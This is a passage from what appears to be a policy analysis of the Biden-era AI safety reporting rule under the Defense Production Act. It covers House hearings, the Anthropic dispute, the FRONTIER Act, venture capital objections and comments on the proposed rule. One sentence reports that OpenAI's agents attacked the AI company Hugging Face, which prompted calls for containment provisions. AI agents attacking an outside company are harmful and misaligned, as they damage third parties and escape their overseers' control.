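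Mace said in her question that companies would have to share their "crown jewel secrets" on "a daily basis". The order required information on "an ongoing basis", and Mace used a phrase closer to that a few minutes later. BIS had sent out one questionnaire by the time of the hearing, and in September it proposed quarterly reports. "Crown jewel secrets" was also an exaggeration, because section 4.2(a) did not require companies to hand over their models' weights.

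Mace raised one of the better objections to the reporting requirement. She quoted John Villasenor, a fellow at Brookings, who had warned that the government would be creating a "target list" for foreign spies and cyberattackers. Anyone who stole the reports would know where the large clusters were and what defenses to expect. The confidentiality rules in section 705 only restrain officials, so they would not protect the reports from hackers.

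The hack of the Commerce Department's email does not show how well BIS protected its surveys, which are separate. The government also had its own security reason for asking how developers protected their models. Whether the reports made the country safer therefore depended on how Commerce stored them and whether it acted on what it learned. Neither side produced evidence on this.

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that members were about to vote on a spending bill that gave no money to a fund for federal technology. He suggested that it made little sense to worry about hacked government databases while refusing to pay for better ones.

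Mace was also concerned about political speech, and asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, even on politics or religion. Thierer warned of "jawboning", meaning informal pressure from officials, and Chilson thought people might avoid using AI tools to say things the government disliked. Companies initially had to report tests on four subjects, which did not include politics or religion. But one of the four was the use of a model to influence "real or virtual events", which officials could have read to include political persuasion. Turner Lee replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability.

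### Huddleston on the separation of powers

Huddleston (2024) made the most careful constitutional argument in her written testimony, *White House Overreach on AI*. She argued that even people who liked the order's policies should worry about how Biden had adopted them. He had acted while both chambers of Congress were holding hearings and considering bills, although Congress had not clearly delegated the task to him and no crisis required such speed.

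She expected the consequences to outlast the order because, she wrote, Congress finds it hard to take back a power once a president claims it. Nobody, she added, should assume that only presidents they agree with will use it. She accepted that Congress might one day create a similar requirement, but she disliked that idea too, because she thought the United States had succeeded with the internet by letting companies and consumers choose its direction. Her argument about the separation of powers, however, would apply to any policy a president adopted this way.

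She described the requirement inaccurately. She testified that developers had to notify the government and "submit to government run 'red teaming'", but Section 4.2(a) required them to report the results of their own tests. Guidance from NIST, the standards agency, would eventually have shaped those tests, but the section did not send government testers into companies or require developers to hand over models. The error matters because government testing would have come much closer to the system of permission that she and McMorris Rodgers feared.

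Huddleston's broader point still holds after the correction. Its legal force, like that of Chilson's similar argument, depends on how widely section 705 reaches. In practice, Congress could have barred the AI reports by amending the Act, and the approaching renewal gave it an opportunity. Nicastro had reminded the Financial Services subcommittee that Congress could change the president's powers under the Act. But an amendment would still have needed Biden's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so Huddleston was right that such powers are easier to claim than to recover.

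### Connolly's and Turner Lee's replies

Connolly described himself as a champion of Congress's powers but defended Biden's decision to act without it. "This is not a serious Congress", he said. By his count, it had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices. None of the 28 AI bills that Chilson had mentioned at the hearing had become law, and Connolly doubted that any would. He argued that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, the others have to act instead.

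Timmons agreed that Congress needed to "get our act together" but answered that its slowness did not entitle the president to legislate. He was right on the law, because Connolly, like Tom Wheeler in January, had explained why Biden used section 705 but had not shown that it was broad enough to cover AI safety reporting.

Connolly also reminded Republicans that their own witnesses had praised the order. He read out three statements from witnesses the majority had invited to an earlier hearing of Mace's subcommittee, on 6 December 2023. One called the order and related White House guidance "important steps", another "a big first step", and the third praised the order's use of NIST's work on managing AI risks.

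The three statements did contain praise, but two also called on Congress to act, and none mentioned the DPA. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, was a better example for Connolly. In the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), the transcript of the December hearing, Hammond said he was particularly impressed by the order's focus on dual-use foundation models. He described its requirements as "basic disclosures" and "minimal safety testing". He mainly feared that the order might slow the government's own use of AI.

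Mace had been milder in December than she was in March. In December, she noted that Biden had used "extraordinary emergency powers", but said that most of the order dealt with specific high-risk uses of AI instead of regulating the technology itself. She called this "a critical distinction". BIS then sent its survey, and the attorneys general published their letter. Mace cited the letter in March when she called the requirement illegal.

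Turner Lee defended the order as "preparation" rather than overreach. She traced it to several years of public work, including a White House statement of AI rights in 2022, NIST's risk framework in 2023 and the companies' voluntary commitments that July. She said it would give companies more certainty about what the government expected. She warned that if Congress did not act, the states and other countries would set the rules.

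She was less persuasive on the DPA. Asked whether Biden's reasoning would let a future president demand secrets from any new industry, she replied that the problem would not arise if Congress set limits. In saying so, she largely conceded that the order had none. She also told Burchett that Biden had used the Act to give the country "some push" to keep it from falling behind China. Safety reports have little to do with that, and BIS gave better reasons six months later. She made a sounder point when she reminded members that the Act supported only certain parts of the order. The order's plans for the federal workforce, research and civil rights did not rely on the DPA, so they avoided this legal problem.

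### Obernolte questions Raimondo

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, questioned Raimondo about the legal basis for the reporting requirement at a budget hearing in June 2024. He argued that Congress meant the Act for securing munitions in wartime. He said the country was not at war and the companies that had to report had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". Raimondo answered that modern defense involved more than "tanks and missiles". She listed AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones, and said "this is all technology".

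This exchange comes from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The group opposed the requirement and chose the excerpt, so the excerpt may leave out some of what Raimondo said. By the group's account, she also asked Congress for more tools for the Bureau of Industry and Security and implied that her department had used the Defense Production Act because it lacked them. The group argued that a lack of tools does not create legal authority.

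In her answer as quoted, Raimondo explained why AI matters to defense but not why the Act allowed the reports. She could have cited section 705, as BIS did that September. Obernolte described the Act too narrowly, since Congress had long ago extended it beyond wartime supply.

His claim about the supply chain weakened within two years of the hearing, as the leading developers became defense suppliers. By February 2026, according to AP, Anthropic was the only one among its peers that did not supply its technology to a new internal military network.

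### Republicans who wanted mandatory oversight

Opposition to Biden's use of the DPA did not always mean opposition to regulating AI. Some Republican senators proposed stricter rules than those in his executive order.

In September 2023, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut published a framework for an AI law under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of the most powerful models. Their framework covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, much like the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and included licensing before release.

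Licensing would have required AI developers to get the government's permission, which critics wrongly thought section 4.2(a) did. But the senators were asking Congress to create the licensing power, so their proposals are consistent with the view that Biden lacked the authority. Still, the proposals show that Republicans disagreed about whether the government should supervise AI developers at all.

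### Precedent and the threat against Anthropic

Mace asked her witnesses whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging field. Thierer and Huddleston said yes, and Chilson saw "no limiting principle". The House Oversight Committee's press release *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024) warned of "a dangerous precedent".

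The Trump administration's February 2026 threat to use the DPA against Anthropic is the obvious comparison to these warnings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or lose its government contract. Officials said they might also invoke the Act or label Anthropic a supply chain risk. AP noted that these two threats seem to conflict, because invoking the Act implies that the company's products are essential to national security, while the label implies that the company endangers it.

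Forcing a company to supply a product is very different from demanding information about it. A priority order under Title I could have forced Anthropic to remove a model's safety limits or to delete ethical restrictions from the contract. A company can object that it does not make the requested product or that the terms are unreasonable. The government may try to overrule the objection, and Bullock told AP that the dispute would then probably go to court.

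A company that receives a demand under section 705 has to answer questions, which takes time and means giving up some secrecy. It can keep selling the same model to the same customers on the same terms, and it does not have to build anything or give up control over how customers use its product.

Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, told AP that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Hegseth's threat was therefore a much larger step than Biden's requirement. It also rested on a different part of the law, Title I, which has been in the Act since 1950 and which Hegseth could use without Biden's example. At most, as Rozenshtein argued, Biden had made it harder to contest the Act's use on AI.

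The threat therefore only weakly supports the prediction Mace drew from her witnesses, which concerned demands for information from other industries. It better fits Huddleston's warning that a president with different aims might inherit the power. Within two years of that warning, a Republican administration was considering a more forceful use of the same Act against an AI company. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman mentioned only ending the partnership and applying the supply chain label, and AP reported that officials appeared to be backing away from the DPA.

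### Renewal of the Defense Production Act

After Republicans won control of the White House and both chambers of Congress, the Act's approaching expiry gave them a chance to rewrite it. The House Financial Services subcommittee, now under Warren Davidson of Ohio, examined it again in 2025 at a June hearing, a July briefing and a further hearing published as *Securing the Supply Chain*. By February 2026, the expiry date had moved from 30 September 2025 to 30 September 2026, according to AP.

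On 8 October 2026, after the second date, the administration announced up to $150 million in Title III funding under the Act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported funding for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. These announcements suggest that the Title III powers were still in use, but they are only indirect evidence that Congress had renewed the Act. Even if the Act had lapsed, the information power in section 705 would have lasted another two years.

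Refineries and pipelines are also not closely tied to the military focus that Zakheim had urged on Congress. Republicans at the March 2024 hearing had criticized Biden for spending DPA money on electric heat pumps, and the Trump administration replaced his energy projects with its own. The Cato Institute, Huddleston's employer, has objected to both administrations' projects. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, described the law as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that administrations of both parties had used to subsidize favored industries.

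### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, who had told Raimondo that the DPA was the wrong authority, later drafted a law that would provide a different one. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its Republican supporters included Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

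The draft was more demanding than Biden's requirement in several ways. The table compares the two, relying for the draft on Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| | Biden's reporting requirement | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The DPA | A new law |
| Main developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 training operations | Those with the most powerful models and over $500 million in annual revenue |
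| Who would see the information | The Commerce Department | The public, with wider access for auditors |
| Outside checks | None | Licensed auditors every six months |
| Maximum penalty | A $10,000 fine and a year in prison | A civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day |
| End date | None | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |

The end date resolves Mace's complaint about the lack of a sunset, and a law would be the decision by Congress that Huddleston demanded. Public reports would also reduce the danger of a secret government file, although auditors would gain access to companies' records and systems.

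The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with Franklin, Trahan and others. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent audits. Obernolte said the bill would focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Commerce officials had defended Biden's reporting requirement in similar terms in 2024.

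Most of the opposition is to the June draft's limits on state regulation. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. Labor unions and some AI safety groups objected. Republicans had disagreed about state regulation at Mace's hearing, where Thierer wanted Congress to override conflicting state laws and Eric Burlison of Missouri thought it might be better to let the states experiment. Turner Lee predicted that the states would act if Congress did not, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed safety laws for the most advanced models. The bill would replace those laws with federal rules.

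The bill has moved slowly. In August 2026, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted new provisions on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 17 September, the bill was still before the committee, which McMorris Rodgers had chaired when she criticized Biden's requirement. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte told a conference he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the same conference that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor". Obernolte called the pace "frustratingly slow", much as Connolly had told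 Mace's subcommittee two and a half years earlier.

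## Andreessen Horowitz's letter and the case for startups and open-source developers

Nancy Mace's warning that the reporting duty would scare off new developers was already familiar in Silicon Valley. In November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an early investor in Facebook, Slack and Lyft, sent him a letter objecting to it. The firm was more concerned with competition than with the president's legal powers. It feared that AI rules would benefit the largest companies and shut out startups and open-source developers.

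### The November 2023 letter

The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The Press Herald also named Amjad Masad of Replit, which makes coding tools, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Meta was one of the largest technology companies in the world, but it shared the startups' interest in unrestricted open release because it published the weights of its Llama models.

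The signatories complained that the order defined dual-use foundation models too broadly. They also argued that it would hurt small companies and open-source developers, and that a few large firms could end up with a monopoly on AI.

The definition was indeed broad, and a small company could not easily rule out that someone could modify its model to do something dangerous. But the reporting threshold exempted smaller models. Commerce could change that threshold, so the complaint is more convincing as a warning about what Commerce might do later than as a description of the requirement in 2023.

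Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He also said OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most AI engineers and entrepreneurs, a "silent majority" who had concentrated on their companies instead of lobbying politicians.

Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, objected to rules "only the largest firms can satisfy". Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, thought lobbyists for large companies might shape the rules at the expense of smaller ones. Ng also rejected one of the fears behind AI regulation, saying he had "a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct". The reporting requirement did not depend on that fear, because it also dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, which concern even people who share Ng's view.

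### The claim about "black boxes"

Safety advocates often call AI models "black boxes" because nobody can fully trace how a model turns an input into an output. According to the letter, recent advances had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. This claim later embarrassed the letter's signatories. Andreessen Horowitz also made it in written evidence to the British Parliament.

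The claim was false. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations, and they have explained only parts of it. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 opinion piece by Lovely that is hostile to the firm, reports that the head of this work at Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later retracted the claim. Carmack also admitted it was wrong and said he had not proofread the letter.

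The error matters because the claim bears on the case for safety reports. If developers could read a model's abilities from its weights, they would have much less need for red-team testing, and the government would have less reason to collect the results. Since they cannot, testing is one of the main ways to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Publishing the weights lets more people run such tests, but it does not make the model's reasoning transparent. The retraction does not affect the letter's economic arguments, which did not rely on this claim.

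### Horowitz's charge of regulatory capture

Horowitz went to Washington in early 2024 to meet lawmakers and White House officials. He told Axios in February that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the established firms it is meant to control. He partly blamed his own side for not joining the debate sooner.

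There were grounds for suspicion. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft had both supported licenses for AI developers. Several large companies had already accepted much of the order's content in their voluntary commitments of July 2023, and they could easily afford the lawyers needed to comply with the order.

But the reporting requirement was a poor way to shut out rivals, because it applied to the largest developers and not to their smaller competitors. No one could keep a newcomer out of the market by refusing its report, the way a regulator can by refusing a license. Altman had also tweeted that he supported regulating established companies working on powerful models, but that governments should be careful not to damage competition.

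Horowitz's charge is more plausible if read as a prediction that reporting would lead to licensing. Axios reported a similar worry among supporters of open-source AI, who saw the order as a possible first step toward restricting open models.

Horowitz also thought the threshold was too hard to enforce. Companies would count their own training operations, and officials had no direct way to check the total. The separate duty to report large computing clusters gave officials a partial check, since few places have enough chips for such a large training run. His complaint is hard to reconcile with his charge of regulatory capture, because a rule that nobody can enforce does little to protect established firms. He suggested instead authenticating content with a digital key that thousands of validators would check. That might help people trace a video's source, but the government would not learn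 from it how a developer had tested its model.

Techdirt, a technology blog, argued that the voluntary framework the Trump administration adopted in 2026 was "significantly worse" for small companies than Biden's approach, because the secretive process kept startups uninformed. This opinion has some basis, because the 2023 order published its threshold and any startup could work out whether it had to report.

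### The endorsement of Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on a 90-minute podcast in July 2024. They argued that Biden's policies threatened startups, which they called "Little Tech", and gave taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their main examples.

Hetzner reports in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that the firm's founders complained chiefly about tax. The Treasury had proposed an annual 25% tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of unsold assets. The tax had a threshold of $100 million, but Andreessen said it would still force startup founders to keep selling shares in their companies to pay it. He called the proposal "sort of the final straw for me". The firm's founders also accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the cryptocurrency industry, in which the firm had invested heavily, but neither complaint concerned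 the Defense Production Act.

Andreessen said the administration would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", referring to the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production. He asked whether officials were creating a cartel out of ignorance or on purpose. According to Hetzner, they were concerned that an order regulating who could operate the most powerful supercomputers would give control to a few large companies.

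Section 4.2(a) required owners of large computing clusters to report them, but owners did not need permission to use them. The requirement did not limit how many chips a company could buy or how many models it could train, whereas OPEC influences the oil price by limiting how much its members produce.

The founders said they had privately warned the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. Andreessen said the White House replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and was "absolutely capable of doing that again for AI", an account he called "verbatim". Hetzner gives only the founders' version and does not name the official. Even if their account is accurate, the remark was not about safety reports, and section 4.2(a) gave Commerce no power to classify research.

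Andreessen welcomed Trump's promise to repeal the order. It is hard to tell how much the reporting requirement influenced the endorsement, since AI was only one of the three subjects and Andreessen said the tax proposal was the deciding factor. Horowitz had already told Axios in February that the firm planned to make election donations.

### The firm's financial interest

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that profits when the startups it invests in grow, so it had a financial reason to oppose anything that made AI startups more expensive to run. Lovely put the firm's size at $43 billion.

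Casado acknowledged this interest in December 2024 while discussing SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", he said, according to Fortune (2024). He thought he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, and admitted that he had been driving it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Lovely also criticized the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for opposing the bill in an article that did not disclose Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company.

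The firm's investments gave it conflicting interests. Techdirt describes it as an investor in OpenAI, which would have gained from rules that protected the leading companies. A financial interest does not make the firm's claim about costs wrong, and the claim can be checked with arithmetic.

### The cost of reaching the threshold

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI models, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a developer uses 40% of that capacity and rents each chip for $2 an hour:

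- 10^26 operations, at 0.4 × 10^15 a second, take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 70 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, the computing costs about $140 million.

To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips running day and night. Depending on the assumptions, the cost ranges from about $56 million, at 50% utilization and $1 per chip-hour, to about $370 million, at 30% utilization and $4 per chip-hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would cost extra. The threshold for computing clusters is also high, at about 100,000 H100 chips in one data center.

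The reports would have cost little compared with these sums. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that its proposed rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, less than 1% of the computing cost of a single training run at the threshold. Even if the work had taken ten times as long as BIS estimated, the total would have been $10 million.

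The calculation helps explain why BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, none of them small. BIS certified that the rule would not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organizations, counting a business as small only if its annual revenue was $47 million or less.

Revenue is a poor way to identify startups, however. A young AI company may earn almost nothing and still spend hundreds of millions of its investors' dollars on computing, so the requirement could have applied to some companies that venture capitalists finance. But a startup that spends $140 million training one model can afford to report on it.

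Models trained mainly on biological sequence data are an exception, because reaching their lower threshold would cost only about $140,000 under the same assumptions. A small biotechnology company or a university laboratory could afford that, and BIS's definition of a "company" could include both. BIS planned a separate survey for these models, so its estimate of zero to 15 companies may leave out their developers. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that reporting would not burden small developers in biology.

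### Who reports on an open-weight model

The order placed the reporting duty on the company that develops a model. If Meta trained a Llama model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have to report on that model whether or not it published the weights. Publishing the weights did not trigger another report, and people who only downloaded the model did not have to report.

Under Section 4.2(a), developers had to report who owned and possessed a model's weights and how the weights were protected. This requirement suits open-weight models badly, because anyone can have a copy once a company publishes the weights. But a developer could have reported that, because the section asked only for a description of any protection and set no minimum standard.

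Many startups fine-tune published models instead of training large ones from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose, such as answering legal questions. BIS's proposed rule counted fine-tuning as training, which could have worried these companies. But a company had to report only if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, so the natural reading is that it would count only the operations in its own run. At the prices in the example, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning, less than 1% of the threshold.

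The order itself was less clear. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a cautious lawyer might have asked whether that included fine-tuned copies. BIS could have settled the question by expressly excluding them in its proposed rule, but it did not.

Many groups outside venture capital were also concerned about regulation of open models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted a letter asking the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. Academics and other civil society groups contributed to the letter, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. Trade associations also raised open-source models in their comments on the proposed rule.

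Large companies joined the defense of open models in July 2026. Techmeme's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, and others sign a letter defending open-source AI*, which summarizes a report by The Information, lists Andreessen Horowitz among the signatories. The signatories argued that open weights increase competition between AI developers and between suppliers of chips and cloud services, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They accepted that the use of open models is difficult to track, which can complicate efforts to stop cybercrime, but replied that many outside researchers can search a public model for vulnerabilities. This argument is more careful than the 2023 letter's claim about black boxes because the signatories admit the risk and propose a way to reduce it.

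### The Commerce Department's study of open weights

A separate section of the order raised the question of restricting open models. It directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, to study the models' risks and benefits and recommend policy. NTIA published its report in July 2024, the same month Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump.

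In its *Recommendations*, NTIA did not call for limits on publishing model weights. It found too little evidence to conclude that limits were currently appropriate, or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included requiring a license before release or banning the publication of some weights. NTIA warned that such restrictions would impose "substantial burdens" on open-weight developers and should require significant evidence of risk.

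NTIA wanted closer scrutiny of some closed-weight models, including compulsory audits where the law allowed them, which is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's charge of regulatory capture. It reasoned that the abilities of the best closed models show what open models are likely to do later. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway".

NTIA's reasoning also supports collecting safety reports. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, so the government needs to learn about dangerous abilities before release. But an open-source developer could reasonably worry that its own reports would provide the evidence for future restrictions, which NTIA deliberately kept as an option.

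### Cheaper computing and more companies

The best reply to BIS's estimate is that it applies to only one point in time, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by half, the training run in the example would cost $70 million. At a tenth of the price, it would cost $14 million, which many more startups could raise.

BIS itself expected more companies to qualify. It based its statement that virtually no model in use reached the threshold on a survey the research group Epoch AI published in April 2024, five months before the proposed rule. BIS thought updates to the thresholds might limit the number of additional companies, but Commerce could have lowered them as well as raised them.

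California legislators tried a more automatic solution by amending SB 1047 to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Charles Foster, quoted in *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the cost condition makes the threshold rise as computing gets cheaper, because a developer must then perform more operations to spend $100 million. But developers need to know which market price to use. Obernolte's 2026 draft protects smaller companies more simply, with its revenue minimum of $500 million a year.

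Raising the threshold would also weaken security. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from smaller models and less computing power. A threshold that keeps rising to spare startups would therefore exempt models as capable as those it once covered. If more companies can afford to build a model with dangerous abilities, the government has more reason to ask them for reports.

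### The firm's proposals in December 2025

Andreessen Horowitz published a plan for federal AI legislation in December 2025, a week after Trump signed an order pressing the states to stop regulating AI. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* describes three main safety proposals: barring children under 13 from using AI without a parent's permission, making clear that criminal law covers acts people commit with AI, and creating a new federal office to study AI's security capabilities. Under the plan, states could still enforce their own laws against harmful uses of AI, in areas such as consumer protection and civil rights.

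The first two proposals follow the founders' earlier recommendation to the Biden administration to regulate what people do with AI instead of how companies develop it. As The Daily Upside describes them, none of the three proposals would require developers to disclose their safety tests. But a federal office would need information from the companies that build the most capable models in order to study them. It would have to rely on what they chose to share unless Congress gave it a power much like the one BIS had claimed under section 705.

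## Trade associations and advocacy groups on the proposed rule

The rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 gave the first full account of how regular reporting would work. BIS gave the public 30 days to comment and asked in particular how often companies should report, how to collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. Three trade associations addressed those questions and asked for easier terms. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, and several AI safety groups wanted BIS to ask for more.

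### How quarterly reporting would have worked

Under the proposal in the Federal Register, a developer would have to notify BIS if it conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same duty would apply to anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a computing cluster above the limit. The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, and any individual in the United States.

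The first notice only had to identify the activities. BIS would then send detailed questions.

| What the company had to do | When |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS by email of its covered activities, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the questions BIS sent in reply | Within 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days of hearing from BIS |
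| Clarify an answer | Within 7 days, unless BIS agreed to an extension |
| Confirm that it had nothing to report, after its last covered activity | On each of the next seven quarterly dates |

For example, a company that planned a large training run for September would have to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If it then had no further covered activities, it would confirm that to BIS every quarter for seven quarters. After that, it would not have to write to BIS until it had something new to report.

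BIS had to ask about training plans, protection of the model weights and red-team test results, all topics that came from the order. It also had to ask for "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS said the order required this too, but section 4.2(a) contains no such general category.

Companies that had fully answered the January 2024 survey would have to report only later changes. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that if a company failed to notify BIS, the government could compel it to produce the information and might prosecute it.

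### The 5,000-hour estimate

BIS estimated that reporting would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. At the time, it expected no more than 15 companies to report. With 15, the estimate comes to about 333 hours per company each year, or 83 hours a quarter. That is about a sixth of the roughly 2,000 hours a full-time employee works in a year. BIS did not explain how it reached the total.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, interpreted 333 hours as the maximum BIS expected each company to spend. That figure is closer to a minimum, because dividing the same 5,000-hour total among fewer companies gives each of them more work. Ten companies would spend 500 hours each, and five would spend 1,000.

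The Chamber argued that the estimate of 83 hours a quarter was too low because a report would need input from lawyers and from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. This is persuasive, since five teams sharing the hours equally would each have about two working days a quarter to gather information, check it and answer further questions.

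Two other trade associations disputed the figure. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA) called it a vast underestimate, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) said its members' experience pointed to considerably more time. Neither these associations nor the Chamber offered their own estimates.

The associations could probably have obtained their own estimate of how long reporting would take. SIIA discussed the January survey in some detail, including its questions about general performance benchmarks and model evaluations, which suggests that some of its members had seen it. A company that had completed the survey would have had some idea of how long it took. BIS's estimate may well have been too low, but the associations gave the agency no evidence of how much too low it was.

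Even a much higher figure would have been small beside the cost of a training run at the threshold. But the burden would be greater than the dollar amount suggests if the hours came from people who would otherwise be testing models for dangerous capabilities.

### Who commented

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), linked to the Koch political network, had campaigned against the government's use of emergency powers since 2023. It would have opposed this use of the Defense Production Act no matter how little time the reports took.

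The trade associations had a more direct interest in the reporting workload. CCIA represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies that together employ nearly half a million people. SIIA has nearly 400 members, including AI developers and companies that use AI in publishing, finance and education.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, promotes policies that favor the use of data in business and government. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* accepted that information about the AI industry would help the government but disagreed with how BIS had chosen the companies. Mozilla (2024) had a stake in open models because it distributes an open-source system for running language models and was investing $35 million in technology startups.

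Support came mainly from nonprofits that work on the dangers of advanced AI:

- METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal valuable and "thoughtfully limited in scope". METR tests models for dangerous capabilities and had evaluated some for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), wanted the government to be ready for rapid advances in AI.
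- The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued that the reports would show whether innovation was meeting military needs and whether companies tested models before release.
- Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which called the rule a "promising first step".

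| Who filed | Main objection or concern | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Misuse of the Act, risk to trade secrets | Withdraw the rule |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Too much work each quarter, unclear instructions | Annual reports, confidentiality |
| CCIA | Too much work each quarter, weak safeguards | Reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, safer submission |
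| SIIA | Too much information, too often | Reports once or twice a year, narrower questions |
| Center for Data Innovation | Computing power is a poor measure of risk | Thresholds based on performance, adjustments for open-source models |
| Mozilla | Unclear duties for open-source contributors | Guidance for open-source projects, threshold reviews every six months |
| METR | Insecure email, no list of dangerous capabilities in the rule itself | Encryption, test results for named dangers |
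| MIRI | Sudden developments between reports | Prompt notice of unplanned training runs, levels of secrecy |
| Center for AI Policy | Unclear what companies had to report | Encrypted file sharing, explicit authorization by Congress |
| Chaudhry | Missing context and selective test results | Raw test data, a confidential channel for staff, a registry of chips |

### Opposing the rule and easing its terms

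Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, said the reports would extend government oversight "into areas it lacks clear authority". In November 2023, according to Americans for Prosperity, he had said that any regulation of AI was the responsibility of Congress. The foundation also objected that the reporting would continue indefinitely. BIS could have met that objection by setting an end date, but this would not have resolved the objection about its authority.

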